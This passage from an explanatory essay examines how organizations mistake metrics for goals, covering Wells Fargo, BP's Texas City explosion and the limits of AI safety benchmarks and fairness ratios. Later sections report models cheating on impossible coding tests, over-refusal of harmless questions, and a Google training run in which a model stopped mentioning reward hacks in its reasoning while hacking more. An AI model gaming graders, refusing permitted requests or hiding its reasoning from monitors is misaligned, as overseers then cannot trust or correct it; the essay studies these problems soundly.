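Two further findings support dissonance as the explanation. The effect was larger among people with a strong preference for consistency, who should be more bothered by a conflict between what they do and what they think, though they may also be slower to drop a habit. Bentley also found that the distortion in players' decisions explained part of incentive pay's effect on their beliefs about the measure.

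The need to justify past decisions explained only part of the effect, which leaves room for attribute substitution. The two explanations are compatible and probably apply to different people in the same company. A director who first sees the dashboard at the review has no past decisions to justify, so only substitution could mislead her. Both could mislead an engineer who has spent a year tuning models to the same dashboard.

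### How can one tell surrogation from gaming?

Both explanations imply that a person who surrogates will behave differently from one who is gaming once the circumstances change. Researchers can check whether the behaviour continues after the reward ends, whether it continues when it leaves the person worse off, and whether the person's belief about the measure has changed. The 2012 pay experiments used the first two checks.

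Outside a laboratory, rewards for a measure rarely stop completely. Even if a developer takes the harmful-reply rate out of its bonus formula, its engineers may still expect the rate to come up when they ask for promotion. People may also keep using a measure out of habit, which can look like surrogation. One way around this is to give people an unfamiliar decision, such as a choice between two products of a kind they haven't reviewed before, where they can rely less on habit.

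A test that imposes a cost works best when the cost depends on the goal itself. In the third phase of the chess experiment, for example, players lost money if they misjudged who was winning. The invented developer could do the same by letting its reviewers bet small sums on which of two models will do better in a new round of open-ended expert testing. Reviewers who released model A only for the bonus would now bet on model B, while those who think A is safer would bet on A and lose.

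Belief is the hardest of the three to test, because almost everybody will say that a harmful-reply rate is not the same as safety, including people who treat it as if it were. Asking about a particular case is more informative, for example how safe each model is and what the testers' report added. People who are gaming the metric may lie about this, especially if they have a release to defend, so the answers should be anonymous, or the questions should ask for forecasts and people should be paid for accuracy.

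A reviewer who trusts the rate today may have trusted it from the beginning, perhaps for good reasons. To show that working under the measure changed that belief, someone has to ask reviewers about it before and after the measure comes into use. Bentley's first phase did this for betting, but companies seldom have anything like it.

A fourth check could help separate the two routes into surrogation. Kahneman says that people who notice a substitution either adjust their answer or drop it. So if a colleague points out that none of the prompts involves a distressed user, a reviewer who had merely substituted the rate for safety should reconsider fairly readily. A reviewer who has used that rate to defend a year of releases has a reason to argue instead.

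## What happened in companies and hazardous industries that managed by such numbers?

Investigators of a scandal or an explosion rely on emails, budgets, and interviews with people who may already have had legal advice. These records show what people did and sometimes what they knew, but seldom what they believed about a number. Investigators also can't run the laboratory tests that separate surrogation from gaming. Most field cases are therefore better evidence that managing by numbers can do harm than that surrogation caused it.

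### Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio

The best-known case is the US bank Wells Fargo, whose staff opened millions of accounts and other products without customers' permission. In a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argued that a count of cross-sales had replaced the bank's aim of building long-term customer relationships. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes them as writing, "the real source of Wells Fargo's problems was measurement".

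Wells Fargo admitted the facts in the settlement announced in the Justice Department's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. According to the department's *Statement of Facts*, the bank told investors that its strategy was to sell existing customers additional products they wanted, needed and would use. It tracked this with a cross-sell ratio, the number of accounts and products per household. A household with a checking account, a savings account and a debit card would count as three.

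The ratio is somewhat connected to the strategy, since people who like their bank may well buy more from it. But it also rises when a banker opens a second checking account that nobody uses. By about 2010, people in various parts of the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches, thought the sales plans were far too high to meet by selling products that customers wanted. Managers responded by pressing harder. Employees forged signatures, made up PINs to activate debit cards, and moved customers' money into new accounts so the accounts would count as funded. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300.

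By 2013 the ratio had come to mean little. It rose by 0.11 that year, and the bank reported record cross-selling. Of that rise, 0.04 came from counting global remittance accounts as a product for the first time. The other 0.07 came from an increase in accounts and products that had been inactive for at least a year.

### Who at the bank had lost sight of the customer?

Some branch employees forged signatures to raise the ratio, which the bank itself called "gaming." Some of them changed the phone number on an account so that the customer wouldn't find out about the account, which shows they knew they weren't serving the customer well.

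Wells Fargo's independent directors commissioned an investigation, and the figures in their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) are also consistent with gaming. The share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to reach. The bank began to slow the growth of the goals in 2013, and by 2016 the share had passed 95%. Employees who believed that more accounts meant better service would probably have been slower to change. But the bank also tightened its controls in those years, so the recovery doesn't show what effect easing the goals would have had alone.

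The division's leaders may not have confused the ratio with service. They had known about gaming since 2002, and in 2004 an internal investigator called it a "growing plague". They came to accept bad sales as a normal part of doing business, and worried that stricter rules on quality would also reduce sales of products that customers did use. That worry may have been misguided, but it was a judgment about a trade-off and didn't depend on that confusion.

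They later worked on a better measure, "active cross-sell", which would count only products in use. While working on it, they recognized that as many as 10% of the products in the published ratio had gone unused for a year, so they knew that the ratio overstated actual use. They never released the new measure, partly because investors might ask about past sales practices.

The chief executive, John Stumpf, is the most plausible example of surrogation. The directors concluded that he relied on decades of cross-selling success and on good results in customer and employee surveys, and was too slow to question the sales model. When people brought him evidence of a problem, he blamed a few bad employees. He had also championed cross-selling for years, and cognitive dissonance theory would predict such resistance in someone with so many past decisions to defend.

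But the directors also described the chief executive as an optimist who admired the head of the division, and said the division played down the problem when it had to report on it. The bank's customer satisfaction surveys may have misled him too. The bank admitted that employees sometimes altered contact details to keep customers, presumably those with complaints, out of the surveys. He could have reasoned well and still reached the wrong conclusion because the information he received had been doctored.

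There is strong evidence of gaming in the branches and good evidence that the division's leaders knowingly tolerated it. The evidence for surrogation is weak and mainly concerns one man. Harris and Tayler's example illustrates how a number can displace a strategy, but it does little to show that anybody mistook the number for the strategy.

The MIT Sloan Management Review article, a reply to Harris and Tayler, blames leadership and incentives, arguing that "scales don't cause obesity". This explanation fits what happened in the branches better than Harris and Tayler's does. But the article goes too far when it adds that companies get what they pay for, because employees who broke the rules cited pressure from managers most often, and pay less often. The cross-sell ratio also affected decisions at the top of the division. In October 2012 the division's risk officer asked why its head was drawing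 up a sales plan that they knew was unattainable. A colleague answered that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric". She had to keep the ratio up for investors, and that could push her toward a bad plan whether or not she believed in the ratio.

### Posting truck drivers' scores

Wells Fargo changed its goals, controls and leadership at about the same time, so the effect of the number alone is hard to isolate. A field experiment can separate such causes. Blader, Gartenberg and Prat (2015), in *The Contingent Effect of Management Practices*, studied a large US trucking firm that was installing electronic recorders in its trucks. The recorders scored each driver's efficiency, including how long the engine idled and how much fuel the driver wasted.

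The experiment covered 143 sites with about 5,000 drivers. At 50 randomly chosen sites, managers posted every driver's name and scores each week. At another 46 they posted the scores with employee numbers instead of names, and at the remaining 47 they posted nothing. The scores did not affect anyone's pay, and promotion depended mostly on seniority.

Across all the sites, the postings made no detectable difference. The firm was partway through a programme that taught staff to value teamwork and initiative, in place of an older culture in which drivers worked for themselves. Posting names reduced wasted fuel by 1.8% at sites the programme had not reached, but increased it by 4.4% at sites that had begun the programme. These effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Postings with employee numbers had no clear effect at either kind of site.

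Microeconomic Insights' *Performance management and workplace culture*, a summary by the researchers, adds that the best drivers at the teamwork sites eased off after the postings began. The researchers think these drivers didn't want to make their colleagues look bad. When the firm's managers saw the results, they stopped the postings immediately.

The researchers randomized the postings, but the firm had already decided which sites would get the teamwork programme first. Those sites differed from the others, for instance in size, and these differences could explain part of the result. That explanation is less likely because the pattern held when the researchers compared only similar sites. Their main analysis covers only about a month after the postings began, so it doesn't show how long the effects last.

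The result suggests that workplace culture can change how people respond to a number, an effect that Akinyele's water plant experiment did not detect. But Blader and colleagues measured performance, not belief. A driver who idled less may have wanted to beat a colleague, or may have learned from the scores what wastes fuel. The scores were also close to what the firm wanted, like the profit metric in the retail experiment. The experiment did not measure unscored parts of the job, such as avoiding crashes or delivering on time, so nobody can say whether drivers neglected them. It shows that a number not tied to pay can change behaviour in either direction, depending on what people think their workplace stands for.

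### How common are such side effects?

Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, searched the management literature from 1950 to 2017. These are the shares of the studies they selected that mentioned each effect:

| Unintended effect | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Gaming | 81% |
| Changed social relationships, such as loss of trust | 81% |
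| Manipulation of information | 74% |
| Selective attention to what the organization measures | 55% |
| Illusion of control | 24% |

Franco-Santos and Otley included only studies that covered harmful side effects, so the table doesn't show that four in five such systems lead to gaming. They also note that the percentages reflect how much attention researchers have paid to each effect. To estimate how common gaming is, researchers would need a sample of organizations that weren't chosen because of their problems.

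The effect closest to surrogation is the illusion of control, in which managers come to believe that their measures accurately reflect actual performance. It is also the least studied of the five. It may be rare, or it may be harder to observe, because a manager's misplaced confidence doesn't leave evidence in the paperwork for an auditor to find, as a forged signature does.

One case in the review directly involves safety. A public inquiry into failings at a British hospital trust concluded in 2013 that senior staff had relied too heavily on the performance system. The trust's culture came to centre on meeting targets, which led to neglected patients and high mortality. Franco-Santos and Otley stress that the decisions that led to this were well intended. The case differs from the Wells Fargo branches in that respect, but people with good intentions may either knowingly chase a target or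 fall into surrogation.

### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

The closest parallel to safety metrics in AI comes from industries where accidents can kill many people at once. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured about 180. A blog post, *US Agency Says Cost Cutting, Ignored Warnings Caused BP Explosion* (2006), describes the refinery's injury rate before the explosion as the lowest in its history and nearly one-third of the sector average. A blog is a weak source for the exact figure, but official investigators agree that BP found its injury rates reassuring.

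Both things could be true because personal safety is different from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill people throughout a plant and in the neighbourhood. A refinery can prevent falls with handrails, good boots and reminders to be careful, but these won't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. That takes inspections, working alarms, sound engineering, and operators who know what to do when something goes wrong.

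The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the explosion. Its retrospective, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, recounts how workers starting up a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. According to the CSB's final report, the tower held 158 feet of liquid at 1:04 p.m., but the control system showed 7.9 feet. Emergency valves opened and sent the liquid into a drum whose stack was open to the air. The liquid shot out of the stack and exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the unit, some of them only 121 feet away.

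At the CSB's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, which gave the company false confidence. Before the explosion, BP had relied mainly on injury rates to measure process safety, and the panel noted that other companies did the same.

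This is better evidence of surrogation than anything from Wells Fargo. The panel found that personal safety at BP had really improved, so the good injury rates didn't depend on fraud. BP also tracked some measures of process safety but apparently "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of better numbers. The equivalent in the invented case of the AI developer is a release team that has the testers' report and still judges safety by the harmful-reply rate.

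Another possible explanation for the mistake is that managers thought a plant where nobody trips over hoses is probably disciplined, and that a disciplined plant probably looks after its pipes. This theory about what injury rates predict could be wrong even if nobody confused injuries with safety as a whole. A manager who held it should have reconsidered after seeing bad process safety results. BP's failure to do so is some evidence for surrogation, but managers may also have rejected the results because acting on them would have been expensive.

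The panel also worked under limits. Its charter barred it from assigning blame or investigating the causes of the explosion. It described what "BP" believed, although people in a large company believe different things, and its members already knew that the explosion had happened. Their conclusion is an informed judgment based on interviews, surveys and documents, but nobody had asked BP's managers before the explosion how likely they thought one was.

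The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had also concentrated on injury rates. Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report* quotes the CSB's finding that this focus had reduced OSHA's attention to rare catastrophes. A plant with few injuries would have been a low priority, however dangerous its equipment was. OSHA's inspectors didn't receive BP bonuses, so those can't explain the agency's priorities. OSHA may have surrogated, treating injury rates as safety itself, or it may simply have used the available data to decide where to send a limited staff.

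Since then the industry has adopted other indicators. A 2010 standard sorts process safety indicators into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use inside a plant. BP began to track indicators including fires, gas releases and overdue inspections. These are much more closely related to the hazard that destroyed the unit at Texas City than a count of minor injuries such as sprained ankles.

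### How much of an injury rate is luck?

Injury rates have a second weakness, even for a company that cares only about slips and falls. US employers usually report recordable injuries, roughly those that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours of work, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Most sites have few such injuries, and small counts vary a lot by chance.

Suppose a plant has 1,000 workers and a true rate of 1 recordable injury per 100 workers a year, or an average of 10 injuries a year. If injuries happen independently, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events. In about 94% of years, the plant will record between 5 and 16 injuries, for a reported rate between 0.5 and 1.6, even if nothing about the plant changes.

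Chance also affects comparisons between sites. Under the Poisson model, the variance due to chance equals the expected number of injuries, μ. If the sites' true rates average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, real differences in safety add a variance of (0.2μ)². The share of the variation that comes from chance is then μ / (μ + 0.04μ²), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + 0.04μ). It depends heavily on the size of the sites:

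| Workers at each site | Expected injuries a year | Share of variation due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 11% |

Chance would account for a smaller share if sites' true rates differed more than assumed here. But with a spread like this one, a ranking of 100-person sites would depend almost entirely on luck, while a comparison of very large companies would reveal some real differences in safety.

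Suppose the 1,000-worker plant pays its manager a bonus for any year in which injuries fall by at least 20% from the year before. A manager who does nothing, leaving the true rate at 1, will still earn the bonus about one year in three. A second manager who reduces the risk by 20% will see the injury count go up more than a quarter of the time. Over a few years, both could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what works.

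The second manager might also notice a more dependable way to earn the bonus. With only 10 injuries expected, persuading two people not to report sprained wrists lowers the count as much as a 20% improvement in safety would. A manager who does this is gaming. A colleague at headquarters who sees the lower rate and sincerely concludes that the plant is safer may be surrogating. A bonus on a noisy measure can therefore produce both gaming and surrogation in the same company.

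Explosions are too rare for their rate to be of much use as a measure of safety. If the chance of a major explosion is 1 in 200 each year at one refinery and 1 in 20 at another, the chance of a decade without one is 95% at the first and 60% at the second. A decade without an explosion is therefore weak evidence that a refinery is the safer kind. The Baker panel warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well, and can make people complacent.

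A larger workforce would make the injury rate less noisy, but the rate still would not measure process safety. BP could not have learned anything about the liquid in the tower from its injury rate, however precise the rate was.

### Conditions that make a number easy to trust

Several conditions at Texas City probably made the mistake easier to make. Small accidents happened often enough to count every month, but the most serious ones were so rare that managers could go a whole career without seeing one. The company had one familiar number for safety. Many of the people who decided how much to spend worked far from the equipment, so an executive in London had to rely on reports to learn about a broken alarm that a maintenance worker might have already known about.

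Wells Fargo shared some of these conditions, with a headline ratio and a chief executive who let the division run itself. But the harm was frequent, and customers and employees complained about it for years, so its leaders had many more chances to learn the truth. The trucking firm had almost none of these conditions. Its scores covered daily events, and its site managers worked alongside the drivers. When the postings backfired, a month of data was enough to show it.

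If an AI developer counts harmful replies to short prompts and worries about catastrophes that have not happened yet, it resembles the refinery more than the trucking firm. That is a reason to check whether AI developers have made the same mistake, but it is not evidence that they have.

### Was it just cost cutting?

The main rival explanation for Texas City is cost cutting. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* states that cost cutting in the 1990s, by Amoco and then BP, left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. CBS News reported that BP ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at its refineries soon after the two companies merged. Budget cuts affected training courses, fire drills and shutdowns for major maintenance. The Baker panel, however, did not have enough information to conclude whether BP had ever intentionally withheld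 money from safety projects for cost reasons.

If BP's executives knew that the refinery was dangerous and cut its budget anyway, surrogation doesn't explain their decision. Some people at BP clearly did know. The CSB's final report has a section headed "Texas City is not a Safe Place to Work", and another that lists "Texas City kills someone" as a key risk for 2005. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said that audits and studies of the refinery had reached executives in London. EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* reports that she agreed when asked whether the findings came down to continued cost cutting despite warnings. But in the same article she also said that BP failed to recognize the warning signs because it was "fixed on" injury rates as a measure of risk.

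These explanations are compatible. An executive who wants to save money has to decide whether the savings are safe, and a falling injury rate suggests that they are. Postponing an inspection lowers this year's costs and may not hurt anyone for a decade, so the rate will still look good after the cut. An executive who mistakes the rate for safety will see no reason to stop cutting, and one who knows better but wants the savings can use the same rate to justify them to the board. The minutes of the board meeting would be much the same in both cases.

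How we hear of such cases also skews the evidence. Investigators went through BP's records because a refinery had exploded. Other companies also relied on injury rates, but most of their refineries presumably did not explode, so nobody asked what their managers believed. To find out how much relying on injury rates adds to the danger, researchers would have to compare many refineries that managed by them with similar ones that watched for leaks and overdue inspections. Major explosions are so rare that researchers might have to wait decades for enough of them.

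## What do AI safety numbers capture, and what do they leave out?

BP's injury rate was a reasonable measure of slips and falls, but it did not cover leaks and explosions. AI companies use many different safety numbers, so anyone looking for surrogation first has to find out what each one counts. Most belong to one of four kinds:

| Kind of number | Example | Who usually sees it | Decision it can affect |
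|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Share of harmful requests that a model refuses | Release reviewers, and customers if the developer publishes it | Whether to release a model, or which one to buy |
| Fairness ratios | One group's hiring rate divided by another's | Compliance staff, auditors, job applicants | Whether to keep using a hiring tool |
| Incident and complaint counts | Reports of harm each month | Support and safety teams, regulators | Whether to investigate or withdraw a feature |
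| Process counts | Safety reviews completed, staff trained | Boards, business customers, regulators | Whether to trust an organization's controls |

Developers publish many of their test scores in system cards or model cards, which describe a model and how it performed in testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control. The developer's staff see the results first, and sometimes they are the only people who see them. Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no public model card, although Google said it had tested the model before release.

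Even a single figure from a system card can depend heavily on the prompt used to measure it. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives cheating rates on coding problems that are impossible to solve. Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time, and the earlier Opus 4.6 cheated 45.0% of the time. With an added instruction against cheating, the rates fell to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The new model cheated less in both conditions, but its rate fell by nearly half when the prompt changed, so neither figure alone shows how often it cheats.

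### Is a model that refuses more often safer?

Testers measure a refusal rate by sending a model a list of harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. The easiest way to get a perfect score is to build a model that refuses everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a test containing only harmful prompts cannot distinguish such a model from one that recognizes harm.

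Real models show a milder version of this problem. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models with higher safety scores tended to refuse more harmless questions that sound risky (rank correlation 0.836). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless questions. A parent who asks how much of a medicine is dangerous for a toddler may need the answer quickly, so some of these refusals could themselves be unsafe.

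The refusal rate can also fall without any increase in harm. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) measures both explicit refusals, detected by keywords, and attack success, the share of harmful requests that succeed. GPT-6-Luna refused 46.0% of the harmful requests sent to it directly, and 2.7% succeeded. DrugAgent, a scientific agent running on the same model, refused only 8.7%, but 1.3% succeeded. Presumably many of the remaining replies neither refused nor gave useful help. A reviewer who saw only the refusal rates would have thought DrugAgent much more dangerous than the model alone.

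A very good score may also mean the test is broken. If a bug keeps harmful requests from reaching the model, no attack will succeed, and a team that hoped for this result has little reason to look for the bug.

### No failures in 300 tests

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 conversations, drawn at random from the kind it expects users to have, and finds no harmful replies. The observed failure rate is 0%, but a model that occasionally fails could have been lucky. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

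(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If 300 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

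A team can improve its result without improving the model. One way is to run fewer tests. If a model fails once in 1,000 conversations, a test with 3,000 conversations has a 5% chance of finding no failures, but a test with 300 has a 74% chance. Another way is to fix the failures and run the same prompts again. The second result may be perfect, but the 3/n bound no longer applies because the team has tuned the model to those prompts.

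The tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each reworded ten times, and the model responds the same way to all ten versions of each. Then the developer has effectively run 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

Published results often omit this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

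The bound also assumes that the test resembles real use, where some kinds of request are much more common than others. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, combined the refusal rates of an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, with estimates of how often each topic comes up in real chats. The model refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate, so it failed to refuse about twice as often on hate. Because harmful requests involving hate are also more common, the estimated number of unrefused requests was about seven times as high, at roughly 70 per million queries compared with 10 for self-harm.

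If a model gives more bad replies about hate than about self-harm, hate isn't necessarily the bigger problem, since one bad reply about self-harm might lead to a death. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity.

### One score for several dangers

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, combines five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the four that seem to test whether a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, so those tests barely distinguished between the models. On the fourth, HarmBench, the average was 67%.

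The researchers then asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse. If it does, one number per model should predict fairly well which items that model will pass. They tested this by hiding some of the results from 81 models on 398 items and predicting them. The best version with one number per model had an error of 0.322 on a standard scale where lower is better. A version with separate numbers for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. HarmBench therefore seems to measure several tendencies, at least for these models.

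Of HarmBench's 398 items, 100 concern copyright and only 56 concern chemical or biological harm. If a new version of a model passes 50 more copyright items than the old one but fails 30 more chemical and biological ones, its score rises by 5 percentage points. Most people would still call the new version less safe. Averaging HarmBench with four other benchmarks makes the decline even harder to see.

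Scores for AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools as well as answer questions, have similar problems. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran several agent-safety benchmarks on models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, gives a model records of what agents did and asks whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches):

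F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives it an F1 of 0.690. That score beats 5 of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Another benchmark, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to help a criminal but fails can look safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, at 0.89 out of 1. But it recognized only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of the 18. A company could reasonably pick the model as the safest or reject it, depending on which score it saw.

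After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with results on a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. This is some evidence that AgentHarm measures willingness to comply with harmful requests, although with only 19 models the true correlation could be much weaker.

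These gaps are common, though not necessarily faults in the tests, since no single benchmark could cover everything. Of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues, 81% tested only known risks with predefined triggers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent benchmarks ran in sandboxes, closed test environments where mistakes can't hurt anyone. An agent may behave differently when it has access to a real company's email.

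### Safetywashing

A safety score can also rise because a model has become more capable in general. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their study after the practice of presenting such gains as progress on safety. They took 26 chat models and combined the results of 12 ordinary tests, in subjects such as mathematics and reading, into one capability score per model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation between models on those tests. They then checked whether models that ranked higher on capability also ranked higher on various safety tests:

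| Safety test | What it examines | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

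For comparison, the study cites a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams designed to measure much the same thing. So a developer that trained a larger model would probably see its TruthfulQA score rise, even if it had done no safety work.

Whether that is misleading depends on what the developer claims. If larger models repeat fewer myths about vaccines, their users are better informed, even if TruthfulQA scores correlate highly with capability. But the score is poor evidence that the developer's safety team achieved anything, and poor evidence about dangers that don't shrink as models improve. Sycophancy is one such danger, since more capable models did worse on the test for it. It led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025, and the invented model A has it too. If a dashboard averages TruthfulQA with a sycophancy test,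 gains on the first can hide losses on the second.

Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good, since a test that produced random scores would also have one. Their results cover models available in 2024, most of which developers have since replaced.

### What did later studies find?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks to check whether tests of the same thing rank models in a similar order. Capability tests mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not. Some pairs of these tests ranked the models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders.

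Two tests that both used an AI model as the judge tended to agree more than two tests of the same concept with different scoring methods, which suggests that agreement depends more on how the tests work than on what they are supposed to measure. A model might therefore improve on several tests at once because its answers suit AI judges, and the agreement between the tests would make the improvement look more reliable than it is.

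BBQ is a widely used test for bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ tracked their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias score in recent commercial releases. A developer may therefore report progress on bias when it has only improved its model's reasoning.

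Ren and colleagues had already found a hint of this in BBQ, which has some questions with a clear answer and some without. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, while scores on the ambiguous ones had a −37.3% correlation. A developer that reports only its scores on the clear questions is mostly reporting reading comprehension.

Sound safety tests can agree only weakly with each other because they measure different behaviours. "Bias", for example, covers many behaviours, from telling sexist jokes to rejecting loan applications, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Desai and colleagues do not treat low correlations as proof of bad tests. They also found that OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, measured something clearly distinct from reasoning or knowledge, as its designers intended.

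Ulurmak and Kurban's survey of 373 studies, which searched the literature up to June 2026, reports that scores often improve while the properties they stand for remain uncertain. For instance, one study of 60 popular benchmarks found that 29 had largely stopped separating the best models from each other. The survey found no single safety protocol that covers several kinds of risk and that developers apply consistently to leading models. Each company chooses its own tests, judges and number of attempts, so system cards from different companies are hard to compare.

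We can't tell from the survey how often a model scores better without being safer. The studies' methods differed too much for Ulurmak and Kurban to calculate an average effect, and researchers who write about benchmarks are more likely to publish on those with problems. The survey does show that the concern extends well beyond one 2024 paper.

### A training run at Google

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search this text for signs of problems such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

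In October 2026, Google described a training run that accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote about shortcuts, or hacks, in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's safety work on the model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the full report. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

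A dashboard that counted open mentions of shortcuts would have shown a large improvement, even though the number left out of the reasoning rose from 112 to 364 in every 1,000 shortcuts. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, as the solutions suggest, the number of unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459. People reading the reasoning would have been less able to catch shortcuts than before.

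Google also found that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. This suggests that the penalty, not just longer training, likely caused the drop in mentions. The experiment was small and wasn't part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

Nobody at Google seems to have mistaken the metric for the safety it was meant to measure, since the company noticed that the two counts had diverged and published both. But it could notice this only because it had measured the solutions themselves as well as the reasoning.

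### Fairness ratios and New York's Local Law 144

Companies that use AI to screen job applicants often track a fairness ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies have used since 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination, so this tool just passes.

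The ratio does not depend on whether the tool selects the right people. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and 300 in each group could do the job well. One tool selects only capable people. Another sets the same quotas but draws names at random:

| | Accurate tool | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Women selected | 240 | 240 |
| Men selected | 300 | 300 |
| Fairness ratio | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Selected people who can do the job | 540 | about 162 |

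The company could also raise the ratio to a perfect 1.0 by rejecting 60 more men. No woman would be better off.

New York City requires some employers to publish such ratios. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that play a substantial part in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary with selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and must notify applicants who live in the city. But the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

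When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the city's rules define the rate as the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large gap in the rates at which an employer selects people from each group. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped score distributions whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 46% of one group and 54% of the other score above the median, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, it will take 4% of one group and 6% of the other, a ratio of about 0.66.

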